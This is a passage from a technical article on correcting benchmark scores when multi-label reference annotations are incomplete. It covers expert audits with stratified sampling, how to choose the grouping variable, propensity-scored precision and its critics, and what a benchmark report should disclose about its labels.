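Under the original labels, the model scores 30 points lower on complex items, but the audit reduces the gap to 11 points. An unweighted average of the 200 audited items would be 0.855, which overweights a group that makes up half of those items but only a fifth of the benchmark.

This formula works for scores that the evaluator calculates for each item and then averages. To get a pooled F1, the evaluator has to count the correct, false and missed labels in each group's sample, scale the counts up to the size of the group, and calculate F1 from the totals across all groups.

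The result depends partly on which items are in the sample. If scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, the 95% margin of error is about three points. The evaluator can reduce it by using the original scores, which are available for all 1,000 items. For each audited item, they calculate how much the new labels changed the score, then add the average change in each group to that group's original score. If those changes have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2, the margin is only about one point. Zhang and Martinez describe prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, two established families of methods based on the same principle. These methods are valid because of how the evaluator draws the sample, so they don't require assumptions about which labels are missing.

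### Choosing the groups

Grouping items by the number of labels in the reference is unreliable because that number is too low for items with missing labels. Suppose 800 items need one label and 200 need six. Annotators label all the single-label items correctly. On 100 of the six-label items they find all six labels, and on the other 100 they stop after one. Their average recall on the six-label items is therefore 58%.

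Grouping by the number of recorded labels puts the 100 incomplete items in the same group as the single-label items. An audit would then find an average recall of 100% in the six-label group and 91% in the one-label group. Annotators would appear to do better on items that need more labels, when they actually do worse.

The corrected score for the whole benchmark would still be right on average, since experts audit a random sample of each group. But the estimate would be less precise, because the sample of supposedly simple items would contain only a few of the badly incomplete ones. The results by label count would also be misleading.

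A better grouping variable is the number of different labels suggested for the item by any annotator or any of several models. An item with six correct labels and only one in the reference will often have several suggestions. Some suggestions will be false and put items in the wrong group, which makes the overall score less precise but does not bias it. If the individual annotations no longer exist, the evaluator can use the models' suggestions alone.

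After the audit, the evaluator can report results grouped by the number of labels the experts found in each item. Each audited item then has to be weighted by the number of items it represents, which in the invented benchmark is eight for the first group and two for the second.

Experts miss labels too, especially on long transcripts. If two experts work separately and compare their answers before settling on the final labels, the overlap gives a rough minimum for the number of labels both missed. They should also mark disputable labels so that the evaluator can report a range of scores, as with the bounds proposed by Nakamura and colleagues.

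### Weighting by the chance that a label is recorded

Auditing even one item is impractical when there are hundreds of thousands of possible labels. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) calculate in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* that checking one Wikipedia article against all 500,000 categories would take almost six days at one second per category. The article on Dante's *Divine Comedy* had 15 categories, but "Dante Alighieri" wasn't among them.

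Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking*, proposed a correction for datasets of this kind. They define a label's propensity, *p*, as the probability that the reference contains the label when it is correct. For a model's *T* highest-ranked labels, the propensity-scored precision is

(1/*T*) Σ *y*ₗ / *p*ₗ

where *y*ₗ is 1 if the reference contains label *l* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose annotators record a label half of the time, and a model correctly assigns it to 100 items. About 50 of those assignments will match the reference, and each counts as two, so the model gets credit for all 100. If every label has the same propensity, the formula simply divides measured precision by reference recall, *r*, which undoes the bias from randomly missing labels.

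The correction assumes that the reference has no false labels and that the propensities are known. Jain and colleagues estimated the propensities for Wikipedia from its category hierarchy. For example, an article in the category "1300 in Italy" should also be in "14th century in Italy". They counted 10 articles with the broader category and 45 with one of its subcategories, which gives a propensity of 10/55, or 0.18. A correct prediction of the broader category would therefore count 5.5 times.

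They then fitted a curve that predicts a label's propensity from how often it occurs, with lower propensities for rarer labels. They fitted another curve to product recommendations from Amazon and suggested using the average of the two curves' settings for datasets where nobody could estimate propensities.

Schultheis and colleagues found that other researchers had adopted these average settings without asking whether they were suitable. The corrections could give impossible results even on the two kinds of data used to develop them. One model had an estimated precision of 197% on a Wikipedia dataset and 326% on an Amazon one. Researchers usually report a normalised version, which divides the score by the highest score any answer could have received. This reduces the two scores to 31% and 30%. Normalising doesn't change how models rank, but it hides the evidence that the propensities are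 wrong, and the result is no longer an estimate of true precision.

Another criticism is that a label's propensity can differ from item to item. Schultheis and colleagues point out that editors are unlikely to forget the category "Italy" for an article with "Italy" in its title, but may forget it for other articles about the country. If annotators miss a larger share of labels on items that need many, propensity also depends on how many labels an item needs.

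Suppose annotators record a label 90% of the time when it is an item's only label and 50% of the time when it is one of six, and both cases are equally common. The average propensity is 0.7. Correcting with this average gives a model that always assigns the label correctly an estimated precision of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 on the single-label items and 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 on the six-label ones. The two errors cancel out for this model, but a model that is better on complex items than on simple ones would score too low, and a model with the opposite strengths would score too high.

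Rough propensities can still be useful for training. Schultheis and colleagues tested this on a recommendation dataset. Some of its users had rated ten randomly chosen items, which made it possible to estimate the real propensities. The table shows how often a model's top-ranked label was correct after training with different corrections.

| Propensities used in training | Top label correct |
|---|---|
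| None | 60.8% |
| Jain and colleagues' average settings | 66.0% |
| The same curve, fitted to this dataset | 48.6% |
| Separate estimate for each label | 73.7% |

The average settings helped even though they matched the real propensities poorly, but fitting the curve to the dataset made the model worse than it was with no correction. Schultheis and colleagues recommend testing models on data with no missing labels, or with labels missing at known probabilities, and say that even a small set of such data is useful.

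For a benchmark with 10 or 30 labels, the audit supplies such a set. It also provides propensities for the items that experts didn't relabel. If the experts find 50 cases of stalled progress and the original reference contains 35 of them, the propensity of that label is about 0.7, with a margin of error of 0.13. With enough audited items, the evaluator can estimate separate propensities for items with few labels and items with many.

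### What a benchmark report should state

Evaluators can make these corrections only if the benchmark's developers publish enough about the labels. According to Harvey and colleagues, many papers don't describe their annotation process at all. Ohman and Koufakou note that in the past, few datasets included each annotator's answers, though this is starting to change.

Menzner and Leidner list what a report on multi-label agreement should contain, including the full label list, the baseline, results for each label and confidence intervals. To let readers judge how many labels are missing and how that affects the scores, a benchmark report should state:

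- whether the guidelines asked for every label that applies, and whether annotators had to consider each one
- whether a blank means "no", "none of these" or "not answered"
- how many people labelled each item, what each of them marked, and how the project combined their answers
- whether annotators saw suggestions from a model, and which model
- whether the developers chose items because certain models had failed on them
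- how often annotators used each label and how far they agreed on it, counting labels that nobody used
- how many items experts relabelled from scratch, how they chose the sample, and what share of the experts' labels the reference already contained, by label and by label count
- each model's score on the original and the audited labels, overall and by label count
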